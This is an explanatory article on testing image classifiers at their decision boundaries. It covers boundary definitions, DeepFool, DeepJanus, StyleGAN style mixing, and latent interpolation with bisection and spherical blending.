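# Testing image classifiers at their decision boundaries by latent interpolation and style mixing

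## Classifiers, decision boundaries and image generators

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a handwritten digit as one of the numerals from 0 to 9, or a photograph as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all of today's classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples instead of programming by hand. Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on images outside the training set. In boundary testing, which supplements that check, testers look for images that the classifier would assign to a different class if they were slightly altered, and judge whether the change of class comes in a sensible place. Ordinary image collections contain few such images, so testers make them with an image generator, a separate neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture.

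### From pixels to class probabilities

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, describe the classifier as a function from such arrays to a list of probabilities, one for each class, which add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. For example, a digit classifier might give a scrawled 5 a probability of 0.62 for "5" and 0.35 for "6", with the remaining 0.03 spread over the other eight digits. Its answer is then 5. This definition does not guarantee that answers with a probability of 0.62 are right 62 per cent of the time.

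The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the most probable class changes, so two or more classes tie there for the highest probability. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal boundary input as one for which the classifier gives two classes a probability of one half each and all others zero. Because an exact tie is unlikely in floating-point arithmetic, in practice they count inputs at or very near the boundary as boundary inputs.

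A simple measure of how close an image is to a decision boundary is the margin, the highest class probability minus the second-highest. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) uses it to screen starting images. The scrawled 5 has a margin of 0.27. Bending its lower stroke until the top two probabilities were 0.49 and 0.48 would reduce the margin to 0.01. The measure is crude because it ignores every class below the top two. Probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 also give a margin of 0.01, although three classes are nearly tied. The margin also measures closeness in the classifier's output, which may not match closeness in the picture. Where the probabilities change steeply, altering only a few pixels may change the classifier's answer even if the image has a large margin.

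### Boundary values in ordinary software

Software testers worked at boundaries long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. For example, the specification of a function that accepts whole numbers from 1 to 100 divides the whole numbers into three groups: too small, acceptable and too large. Testers call each group an equivalence partition, because the program should treat all its members alike. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), a basic syllabus for certified testers, explains that one test from each partition should in theory be enough. Boundary value analysis instead tests 0, 1, 100 and 101, the values on either side of each boundary.

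The reason is that programmers tend to make mistakes at boundaries. If someone writes "less than 100" where the specification has "at most 100", the function handles 50 and 5,000 correctly and fails only at 100. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, count the faults the technique catches in a login field that requires at least six characters. A programmer can correctly define "too short" as "length ≤ 5" or "length < 6". Replacing the comparison sign in each version with each of the five wrong ones gives ten faulty programs, and testing lengths 5 and 6 exposes eight of them. The other two, "length = 5" and "length ≠ 6", pass both tests, but adding lengths 4 and 7 exposes them.

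Researchers once disagreed about whether boundary tests find more faults than random tests. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto, 2022) cites an early experiment that favoured random testing and later studies that contradicted it. One of these later studies compared the methods on a real software project and found that boundary value analysis detected faults more effectively than both random testing and one test per partition.

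### Why the technique does not carry over to images

Boundary value analysis depends on order. The ISTQB syllabus restricts it to partitions in which everything between two members is also a member. If 1 and 100 are acceptable, for example, so is 37. Images have no such order. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072. The number 100 has only one neighbour across its boundary, but an image can be changed in thousands of directions. "Between" also loses its usual meaning, because the pixel-by-pixel average of two 7s with different slants may look like two faint, overlapping 7s, which nobody would write. Hamburg and Roman warn that their technique is not readily applicable when several variables determine the input.

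There is also no written partition that lists which pixel arrays count as a 7. Dobslaw and colleagues point out that even for ordinary programs, testers lack a clear and objective method for finding the partitions. Those testers can at least read a specification, while for images the nearest thing to a specification is what people see. A tester of the 1-to-100 function can check the program against a known boundary, but a tester of a classifier has to find by trial where the answer changes and then ask people whether it should change there.

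Recognisable images form a tiny region of the space of all pixel arrays, and an image of 784 random pixels almost always looks like television static. Researchers call this the semantic manifold problem. An ordinary function can reject a meaningless input with an error message, but a classifier accepts any array of the right shape, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) observe in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. An animal classifier that receives a picture of a car will return the name of an animal. A search through raw pixels can therefore easily produce meaningless images. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits by running the same kind of search twice, each time for images that caused a given level of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal activity is. The search over raw pixels returned noise or digits covered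 in noise, while the search over an image generator's codes returned digits that looked natural.

### Latent codes and two kinds of generator

A latent code is the vector of numbers from which a generator produces an image. A small change to one of these numbers usually changes the whole image slightly, perhaps by altering the curve of a stroke, whereas changing one pixel affects only that point. The code can be only modestly smaller than the image. For MNIST digits, Kang and colleagues use codes of 400 numbers for images of 784 pixels. Latent codes are useful to testers because most codes near those of real images also produce recognisable images.

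*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, a generator made of two networks trained together. The encoder takes an image and returns a mean and a variance for each number in the image's code. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and rebuilds the image. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt image differs from the original, and a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution departs from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The penalty gathers the codes of all training images around a common centre, so a random code drawn from the same region has a good chance of decoding into a sensible image. The encoder is convenient for testing because it supplies a code for any existing image, which lets a search start from a real test image, as in SINVAD, the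 tool that Kang and colleagues built.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a random code into an image, and the discriminator receives both real and generated images and estimates which are real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to the method, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Training adjusts the discriminator to bring its score for generated images towards 0, and adjusts the generator to bring the same score towards 1. After training, the tester needs only the generator. Because a basic GAN has no encoder, it cannot find the code for a given photograph, so a search normally begins from an image the generator has made.

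### How StyleGAN builds an image

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a GAN whose internal layout lets a user alter the large and small features of an image separately. Generation starts with a random vector *z* of 512 numbers. An eight-layer mapping network converts *z* into an intermediate code *w*, also of 512 numbers, and all later steps use *w*.

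Because the distribution of *z* is fixed in advance, the mapping from *z* to images has to bend around any combination missing from the training photographs, such as long-haired men, so that no *z* produces it. The code *w* has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can straighten out much of the bending. Karras and colleagues tested this by adding up how much the image changes along paths between two codes, on a scale fitted to human judgements of similarity. The average was 412.0 for a conventional generator and 200.5 for a style-based one that moved through *w*. They also note that the space of *w* may contain regions that no *z* maps to and that the generator renders badly, which matters for testing because these regions can lie even between two good codes.

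A second network, the synthesis network, draws the picture. It starts from a small block of numbers, 4 × 4 in extent, which is the same for every image, and enlarges it in stages, with two layers at each resolution. Each layer receives its own copy of *w* and converts it into a "style", which is a scale and a shift for every feature map. (A feature map is a grid that records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place.) The layer then recalculates every entry in the map:

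new value = scale × (old value − mean of the map) ÷ standard deviation of the map + shift

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall strength that the previous layer's style gave the feature map. Each style therefore controls only one step of image generation before the next style overrides it. Separate random noise at each layer produces incidental details, such as the exact positions of individual hairs.

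The early layers work on a coarse grid and the late ones on a fine grid, so their styles control different things. In the face generator of Karras and colleagues, which has 18 layers and produces images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the styles for the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids set pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Those for the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 grids set smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and the rest mainly set the colour scheme and fine texture. Weißl and colleagues describe the same pattern in StyleGAN2, a later version, where the first three layers of *w* affect overall shape and perspective, the next four affect texture and finer structure, and the last ones affect little but colour.

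Every layer normally receives the same *w*, but in style mixing some layers receive the code of one image and the rest receive the code of another. Karras and colleagues introduced style mixing as a training measure, using two codes for a large share of the images generated during training so that the network would not learn to rely on neighbouring styles matching. Boundary testers have since used it to move an image towards another class. A user can also apply truncation, which pulls *w* towards the average code and gives more typical, less varied images.

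Testing the boundary between two chosen classes, such as the digits 5 and 6, requires a generator that can produce a requested class. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) describes how to add this ability to StyleGAN2. A learned table converts the class into 512 numbers, which enter the mapping network together with the random vector *z*. The class therefore affects the image through *w*, so blending the *w* of a 5 with the *w* of a 6 blends class information as well as slant and thickness. The paper also reports that turning off style mixing during training considerably improved image quality on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. A generator trained with those settings has not been trained on mixed codes, which some boundary tests use as input.

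### Valid images, preserved labels and faults

A generated image has no guaranteed correct label. Suppose a search starts from a clear 5, the seed, and stops at an image that the classifier classifies as a 6. If people still read the image as a 5, the classifier has misclassified a clear case, and the image is a fault. If people read it as a 6, the search has changed the digit itself and the classifier is right. If they see only a scribble, the image has no correct class, so the classifier has not misclassified it.

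Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task. The 5 and the 6 are both valid, and the scribble is not. A valid image need not be realistic, since a crudely edited dog can look fake and still be clearly a dog. Label preservation is a stricter requirement, under which people must still assign the image to the seed's class. If some people read an image as a 5 and others as a 6, as can easily happen near a boundary, neither label from the classifier counts as a fault, because the correct class is unclear.

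An image generator can produce mostly valid images that rarely keep their original label. Riccio and Tonella used SINVAD to generate 100 misclassified images from house-number pictures of the digit 5 and showed each to two crowd workers. Of the images on whose validity the two workers agreed, 90 per cent were judged valid, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed a 5. For the rest, the expected answer "5" no longer applied, so the classifier's answer may have been correct. On MNIST, SINVAD preserved the label in 58 per cent of valid images, against 99 per cent for DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to existing images and so stays close to the original digit.

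The percentage of images that preserve their label depends on the denominator. Riccio and Tonella use only valid images, whereas *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses all generated images. A tool that generates many unrecognisable images therefore scores better under Riccio and Tonella's method, which excludes them.

### The image collections

The experiments repeatedly use five public datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. FashionMNIST has the same size and format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories from the retailer Zalando. SVHN has 32 × 32 colour images of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View, often with parts of neighbouring digits in the frame. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and trucks, also at 32 × 32 pixels. The 1,000-class version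 of ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs. Weißl and colleagues use only its first ten classes, mostly fish and birds, at 128 × 128 pixels.

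## What counts as a boundary test

Researchers define a boundary test in different ways. Some look for a pair of similar inputs that the classifier labels differently, and some look for the smallest change that alters the label of a chosen image. Others look for an input for which the classifier gives two classes equal probability. These definitions often lead to similar images, but a tool that does well by one definition can do badly by another.

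### Three definitions

The frontier pair requires the least information from the classifier. Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, define it for any program P that sorts inputs into classes. The tester chooses a measure of distance between inputs and a tolerance δ. Two inputs *a* and *b* then qualify if

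P(a) ≠ P(b) and distance(a, b) ≤ δ

The formula does not use probabilities, so it works even for a classifier that returns only a class name. For images, the distance might be the Euclidean distance between pixel arrays, the square root of the summed squared differences. For ordinary software, Dobslaw and colleagues avoid a fixed tolerance by dividing the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs and looking for high values. A classifier's answers are either the same or different, so this ratio would rank pairs with different answers by how close their inputs are.

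The second definition starts from a seed and looks for the smallest change that gives it a different class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as

Δ(x) = the minimum length of r such that answer(x + r) ≠ answer(x)

where *x* is the seed and *r* is a list of changes to its pixels. The problem has an exact solution for a two-class classifier that computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and answers according to its sign. The smallest change is then r = −f(x)w ÷ ‖w‖², a step perpendicular to the boundary. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, takes the step that would be right for the approximation, and repeats this until the answer changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2 per cent to make sure that the image ends up on the far side.

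This procedure does not guarantee the smallest change. The smallest change must meet the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that DeepFool's changes do not always do so. Merabishvili and colleagues use a narrower version of the definition, looking for the smallest blending weight that changes the classifier's answer on a path between two latent codes. A smaller change may exist in some other direction.

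The third definition is equal probability. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) defines the boundary between classes *s* and *t* as the set of inputs to which the classifier gives both classes the same probability. The ideal of Weißl and colleagues is stricter because each of the two classes must have a probability of one half, which leaves zero for all other classes.

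These versions differ when there are more than two classes. Probabilities of 0.05 for "5", 0.05 for "6" and 0.90 for "8" satisfy the formula of Karimi and colleagues, although the classifier predicts 8. Their search avoids such cases by giving up when a third class becomes the most probable, and otherwise stops once the two probabilities differ by less than 0.0001. An image with 0.30 for "5", 0.30 for "6" and 0.05 for each of the other eight digits lies on the decision boundary but does not meet the ideal of Weißl and colleagues.

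### Inputs that meet one definition and fail another

Imagine a series of images in which the lower stroke of a 5 curls upwards until the digit becomes a 6. The position *t* runs from 0 to 1, and the classifier changes its answer at 0.5:

probability of "6" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − 0.5)))

The constant *k* sets how steeply the probability changes. If *k* is 1,000, the probability of "6" is 0.00005 for the image at 0.49 and 0.99995 for the image at 0.51. With a tolerance of 0.02, these images form a frontier pair. Yet both margins are above 0.999, so a tester who looked only for nearly equal probabilities would discard both. An exact tie exists at 0.5, but image files normally store each pixel as one of 256 levels, so there may be no file for that position.

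The reverse happens if *k* is 0.1. The image at 0.1 then has a probability of 0.49 for "6" and a margin of only 0.02, so it looks like a good boundary input. But the answer does not change until 0.5, so this image has no partner within the tolerance. This classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities for every image in the series, so a small margin is little help in locating where its answer changes.

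The smallest change can fail both of the other definitions. Suppose DeepFool starts at 0.1 with the steep classifier. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.4, and DeepFool's extra 2 per cent takes the image to 0.508. The classifier is confident about this image, giving "6" a probability of 0.9997, and the image is too far from the seed for the two to form a frontier pair.

An input with equal class probabilities need not resemble the seed, and Weißl and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the difference. A search like theirs could start from a thin, upright 5 and end at a thick, slanted figure halfway between 5 and 6, even if a slight curl in the original would have changed the classifier's answer. This is useful to a tester who wants new inputs, but it does not measure how much the seed can be altered before the answer changes.

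### Targeted and untargeted search

A 5 can turn into a 6, a 3 or a 9. An untargeted search, such as DeepFool, accepts any change of class. At each step, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary of every rival class and moves towards the nearest. A targeted search starts with a chosen target class and looks for the boundary between that class and the source class.

Karimi and colleagues fix both classes in advance. Weißl and colleagues target the class with the second-highest probability because its boundary is likely to be close. They distinguish a rigid target, which stays the same during the search, from a dynamic one, which can change if another class proves easier to reach. According to Merabishvili and colleagues, targeted search usually needs fewer attempts because it explores only the region between two classes. It also lets a tester test for a particular confusion that matters,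 such as "cyclist" with "pedestrian", which an untargeted search might never find.

A test that fixes a pair of classes can fail because the classifier assigns images between them to other classes. Karimi and colleagues paired random training images from two classes, averaged their pixels and repeatedly halved the interval in which the predicted class changed. On CIFAR-10, this found a tie between the two intended classes for only 12 per cent of the pairs with one network and 14 per cent with another. Their own method, DeepDIG, first trains one network to alter an image of class *s* until the classifier labels it *t*, and a second network to alter the result until the classifier labels it *s* again. Halving the interval between these two altered images succeeded for 71 and 74 per cent of the pairs.

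### Boundary tests and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier misclassify it. Such an image has crossed a decision boundary, and a standard way to produce one is to find the smallest change to a seed image that changes its class. These changes can be tiny even for accurate classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured their size relative to the length of the image, treated as a vector of pixel values. The average was 20 per cent for LeNet, a small network with a 1 per cent error rate on MNIST, and 2.3 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network with an 11.5 per cent error rate. It was 0.19 per cent for GoogLeNet, a much larger network that classifies ImageNet photographs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that a well-trained LeNet can be made to change its classification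 of more than 90 per cent of MNIST test digits without altering any pixel by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Weißl and colleagues use boundary tests to check how a classifier handles new pictures, such as a 5 in a handwriting that is missing from the training set. An adversarial example instead tests robustness, because the picture should look the same to people and the classifier should therefore give the same answer. In their later comparison of test generators, Riccio and Tonella argue that pixel noise matters more for security than for ordinary functional testing, because cameras rarely produce such patterns unless they malfunction.

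If an adversarial alteration is truly imperceptible, the correct class is still that of the seed, and any other prediction is a fault. The correct class of a boundary input may differ from the seed's, so people have to judge the input before a tester can call a prediction wrong. Karimi and colleagues add that adversarial examples are close to the boundary but not borderline by their definition, because the classifier need not give the two classes equal probabilities.

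The two approaches still explore the same boundary. The boundary can be very close to an image of a 5 in the direction of faint noise and much further away in the direction of changed handwriting, so the distance a search finds depends on which changes the search can make.

### DeepJanus and its editable inputs

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, define the "frontier of behaviours" as a set of pairs of similar inputs, where the system handles one input of each pair correctly and the other incorrectly. This is stricter than Zhu and Bayley's definition, which only requires two different answers. Part of the motivation was ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, which requires engineers to identify unsafe situations and show that these are sufficiently implausible. By the same reasoning,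 a digit classifier passes if it misclassifies a 5 only when nobody can read the digit any more, but failing on legible 5s is a deficiency.

Riccio and Tonella built a tool called DeepJanus to find such pairs. It edits a compact description of each input instead of its pixels. For a handwritten digit, a tracing program converts the 28 × 28 image into Bézier curves, smooth curves each defined by a start point, an end point and two control points. DeepJanus moves one of these points and converts the curves back into pixels. The result still looks like pen strokes because the description cannot represent isolated specks of noise.

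The second application was a lane-keeping system, which predicts a steering angle from a car's front-camera images. The editable input is the road in a driving simulator. A smooth curve through control points forms the centre line, and moving a point bends the road. The road must fit inside a square of fixed size, must not cross itself and must have different start and end points. Everything else stays constant, including the flat, two-lane asphalt surface, the grass on either side and the clear weather.

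### How DeepJanus evolves pairs

DeepJanus uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, randomly changes them and retains the best. Each candidate is a pair of inputs. DeepJanus makes the first pairs by copying a seed that the system handles correctly and moving one point in one of the copies. In each later generation, it selects promising pairs, alters one member of each and runs the system on the results.

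The algorithm judges each pair by two fitness functions. The first measures closeness to the frontier. For digits, each image receives a score:

score = probability of the expected class − highest probability of any other class

Each image in a pair has a score, which is positive if the classifier labels the image correctly and negative if it doesn't. If the product of the two scores is positive, that product is the fitness value. Otherwise the value is −1. Lower values are better. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a value of 0.72. Edits that reduce the scores to 0.3 and 0.1 lower the value to 0.03, and it drops to −1 once one of the images is misclassified. If both are misclassified, the product is positive again, so the function also penalizes pairs that have crossed the boundary together.

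DeepJanus gives the same value to every pair that straddles the boundary, whether the scores are 0.99 and −0.99 or 0.01 and −0.01. It therefore searches for frontier pairs without favouring equal probabilities. For the car, the score is half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane during the drive, so it becomes negative when the car leaves the lane.

The second function rewards pairs that are new and whose members are similar:

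quality = distance to the nearest pair in the archive − k × distance between the two members

The archive stores the frontier pairs found so far. In preliminary runs without the first term, the search tended to get stuck in a small part of the frontier. Riccio and Tonella set *k* to 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads, which gives novelty more weight than similarity.

DeepJanus adds a new frontier pair to its archive if the pair is far enough from every pair already there. If it is too close to one of them, DeepJanus keeps whichever of the two has the more similar members. If a candidate's seed already has a pair in the archive, DeepJanus replaces the candidate with a new one from a seed that has none. The digit runs used 100 candidates and 4,000 generations. The road runs, which required a simulated drive for every evaluation, used 12 candidates and 100 generations. Riccio and Tonella repeated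 each run ten times.

### The frontiers of good and poor systems

Riccio and Tonella trained a good and a poor version of each system to see whether the frontier reflects quality. The digit classifiers had the same architecture and training images but different learning rates, and the good one reached 99.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.34 per cent for the poor one. The poor lane-keeping system learned from a single winding road, while the good one's training data included 30 varied roads.

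For each digit classifier, crowd workers judged 90 misclassified images from the frontier, nine for each digit, with one worker per image. An image counted as valid if the worker named the seed's digit. For roads, Riccio and Tonella used an American design guideline that recommends a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at 15 miles per hour, the speed of the simulated car.

| System | Frontier inputs assessed | Valid | Share valid |
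|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.11% accuracy | 90 | 69 | 77% |
| Digits, 84.34% accuracy | 90 | 82 | 91% |
| Lane keeping, varied training roads | 142 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Lane keeping, one winding training road | 229 | 56 | 24% |

The paper's central claim is that a well-trained system's frontier lies almost entirely outside the valid inputs, while a poorly trained system's frontier runs through them. The driving results fit this claim well. The well-trained system left its lane on only one valid road, whose tightest curve had a radius less than half a foot above the guideline minimum. On its invalid frontier roads, the tightest curve had an average radius of 37 feet, about a fifth below that minimum. Bends this sharp are plausible, so "invalid" here means that engineers should not build the road, though a car might still encounter one. The search also cannot prove that no other valid road causes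 a failure, especially in rain or traffic, which the road model leaves out.

For digits the claim is much weaker. Workers still recognised 77 per cent of the frontier images from the good classifier, so it made many mistakes on legible digits. These images were harder to read than those from the poor classifier. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers' average confidence in the digits they recognised was 0.46 for the good classifier and 1.52 for the poor one. The validity test wrongly counted a 5 that had turned into a clear 6 as invalid, although this would be a valid input with a changed label. It could also count a scribble as valid, because workers had to choose one of the ten digits and might guess correctly.

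Riccio and Tonella's later comparison of test generators corrected both problems. Two workers judged each image and could answer that it was not a digit. The comparison used a different MNIST classifier, and all the seeds showed a 5. Whenever the two workers agreed on whether a DeepJanus image was valid, they judged it valid, and 93 per cent of the valid images still showed a 5. So even a good digit classifier can have a frontier that runs mostly through legible digits.

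People could still tell the good and poor systems apart by their frontiers. In another survey, two workers compared an input from each frontier and chose the easier digit to read or the easier road to drive. When they agreed, they chose the poor system's input for 95 per cent of the digit pairs and about 90 per cent of the road pairs.

The numerical measure of frontier size separated the systems less clearly. Riccio and Tonella defined a frontier's radius as the average distance of its inputs from a simple reference, either a digit in a handwriting-like font or a straight road. For misclassified digits, the radius was 10.60 with the good classifier and 10.33 with the poor one, a statistically significant difference of less than 3 per cent. For roads on which the car left its lane, the difference was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but it was for the paired roads on which the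 car stayed in its lane.

DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to pixels, produced images with radii of 9.89 for the good classifier and 9.98 for the poor one, not a significant difference. DLFuzz barely changes its seeds, so most of the radius probably reflects the distance between ordinary handwriting and the reference font. The comparison suggests that better training moved the boundary outwards for changes in the strokes but not noticeably for pixel noise. The claim about well-trained systems therefore holds, at best, for the changes that the input model allows. DeepFool's results show how close an accurate classifier's boundary can be when a search may alter every pixel.

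### Why photographs need a learned generator

DeepJanus depends on a good editable description of the input. A few curves capture nearly everything that matters about an MNIST digit, which is a pale stroke on a black background. The colour photographs of house numbers in SVHN are harder to describe this way. When Riccio and Tonella applied the same tracing method to them in their later comparison, it reduced them to black-and-white outlines. Of the images on which two workers agreed, 61 per cent were valid, and only 9 per cent of the valid ones kept their original label. Only one of 100 images passed one automatic check for images unlike the training data, and none passed another.

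Riccio and Tonella found no effective description for ImageNet images and left DeepJanus out of that experiment. Weißl and colleagues likewise could not apply DeepJanus to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. An outline of a dog omits its fur, the lighting and the background, all of which may affect the classifier's output. Testers could instead build a three-dimensional scene in a graphics engine and edit it, but they would have to model every kind of object, and they would be testing the classifier on rendered images instead of photographs.

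An image generator learns its description of images from photographs. Its latent code replaces the control points, so a search can change a dog's shape or fur without anyone specifying how dogs vary. However, the tester loses the explicit rules for rejecting invalid inputs. DeepJanus can reject a road that crosses itself before the simulation starts, but a latent code contains no comparable rule against a dog with five legs.

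## Finding the class change between two latent codes

The simplest search with an image generator starts from two images that the classifier labels differently. A tester converts both into latent codes, blends the codes in varying proportions and looks for the proportion at which the classifier's answer changes. If E is the encoder and D the decoder, the blend of images *a* and *b* is

x(t) = D((1 − t)E(a) + tE(b))

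where *t* runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.25, each number in the blended code is three quarters of the value for *a* plus one quarter of the value for *b*.

Pixel blending applies the same weights to the images themselves, which superimposes two faint digits. *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space* (2020) compares this to a cross-dissolve in film and finds that images decoded from blended latent codes look much more realistic, though often with visible flaws. In *SINVAD* (2020), the workshop paper that introduced their tool, Kang, Feldt and Yoo tracked the classifier's internal activity along both kinds of path between two digits. The pixel path went straight across regions with few real images, while the latent path passed through those regions quickly and spent more time where real images are common.

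The position *t* does not measure how much of the second class is in the picture, so a class change at t = 0.37 does not mean that the image is 37 per cent a 6. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (2018) says that each successive image should ideally be realistic and a little less similar in meaning to the first, but it calls such similarity ill-defined. The ends of the line also need checking, because at t = 0 the formula gives the decoder's reconstruction of *a*, which the classifier may label differently from *a* itself.

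### Halving the interval

Testing evenly spaced blends wastes most of the work. Bisection tests the middle of the line, keeps the half whose ends have different answers, and repeats. Suppose the classifier answers 5 below t = 0.37 and 6 above it:

| Query | Position tested | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 6 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
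| 4 | 0.3125 | 5 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | 5 | 0.34375 to 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.37012 | 6 | 0.36914 to 0.37012 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries reduce it to 1/1,024. Evenly spaced blends would need 1,023 queries for the same precision. Bisection uses only the predicted class, so it works even if the classifier returns no probabilities.

The images at the two ends of the final interval form a frontier pair only if they are similar enough. A small difference in *t* does not guarantee this, because some decoders change the image abruptly at certain points. A tester can continue halving the interval until the images meet the chosen tolerance.

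### Lines with several class changes

Bisection assumes that the class changes only once along the line. If the classifier outputs 5 up to t = 0.22, 6 up to 0.31, 5 again up to 0.60 and 6 from there on, the first query at 0.5 returns 5. Bisection then discards the lower half and converges on 0.60. The class does change there, but a tester looking for the smallest change that alters the class needs the crossing at 0.22. Using 0.60 instead overstates how much blending the seed tolerates by a factor of almost three.

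A coarse scan reduces the risk. Given 21 evenly spaced images, including both ends, the classifier would return 5 at 0.20 and 6 at 0.25, and the tester could then bisect that interval. The scan can still miss a stretch of 6s that is narrower than 0.05 and falls between two tested positions.

A third class on the line stops the search used by Karimi and colleagues. When they blended the pixels of randomly paired MNIST images, the search reached the intended boundary for 79 per cent of pairs with a convolutional network, but for only 48 per cent with a simpler, fully connected one. Pairing each image with the one that the network represented most similarly raised the convolutional network's rate to 86 per cent but lowered the fully connected network's to 23 per cent. The blends also looked poor. On FashionMNIST, images at the boundary between trousers and pullovers showed both garments at once.

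A tester who does not need a particular target class can avoid these failures by checking only whether the classifier still predicts the source class. Bisection then always reaches a boundary of the source class, although the class on the other side may be 3 instead of 6.

Several studies show that straight lines often leave a class and return, even when both ends belong to it:

- Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, estimated that a random blend of two images from one ImageNet class stays in that class about 80 per cent of the time. One line between two images of the same class crossed four other classes.
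- In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 11 per cent of the lines between correctly classified images of ships left the "ship" class.
- *Neural Expansion* (2026) shows several class changes along some lines between two MNIST images of a 6, with a fully connected network.

A class can form a single connected region even if some straight lines between its images leave it. When a straight line left the class, Fawzi and colleagues moved its midpoint back into the class and repeated the procedure on each half. They tested 1,000 pairs in each of three settings and always found a path that stayed inside the class at the points they checked. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the test from paths to surfaces. They joined four images of one class in a loop and tried to fill the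 loop with images of that class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops on six ImageNet classifiers. However, the simplest surface, a plain blend of the four corner images, worked without subdivision for only 6.5 to 41.5 per cent of loops, depending on the classifier. The regions therefore appear to be connected but irregular, so a straight line can cross a dent in the boundary and re-enter the class.

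All these measurements used straight lines through pixel space. A straight line between latent codes traces a curve through pixel space, and that curve may cross decision boundaries more or less often than a straight line would.

### Spherical interpolation

A straight line between two codes can also pass through codes that the decoder rarely handled in training. Many generators draw their codes from a standard normal distribution, in which each number has mean 0 and variance 1. A code with 400 numbers then has a squared length of about 400, so its length is about 20. The midpoint of the line between two independent codes is their average, and averaging halves the variance of each number, so the squared length there is about 200 and the length is about 14.

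Few random codes are that short. Their lengths have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the midpoint is some eight standard deviations below the average. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the equivalent figures for codes of 100 numbers, where the length falls from 10 to about 7, and shows a generator producing weak images near the middle of straight lines between codes. Such images are misleading for a boundary tester because the classifier's answer may change in response to a bad picture from the decoder rather than a 5 turning into a 6.

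White's remedy is spherical linear interpolation, often shortened to "slerp", which follows an arc instead of a straight line. For codes *u* and *v* separated by an angle θ, the blended code is

s(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) × u + sin(tθ) × v] ÷ sin θ

Two random codes of 400 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so at the midpoint the formula gives each a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, which restores the length to 20. Bisection works the same way along the arc, though it may find the class change at a different *t*.

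The length stays constant only if both codes have the same length. Otherwise the arc can bulge, making some blends longer than either code, as *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) illustrates. Rescaling every blend to the typical length avoids the bulge but can alter the two original codes. Another option in the same paper changes the length in proportion to *t*, from that of one code to that of the other, which leaves both original codes unchanged.

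*Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) shows that even a code with the most likely length can be a poor input for the generator. White warns of "dead zones", parts of the code space that correspond to nothing in the training data. According to *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017), spherical interpolation also destroys the simple arithmetic that lets users add or remove a feature by adding or subtracting a vector.

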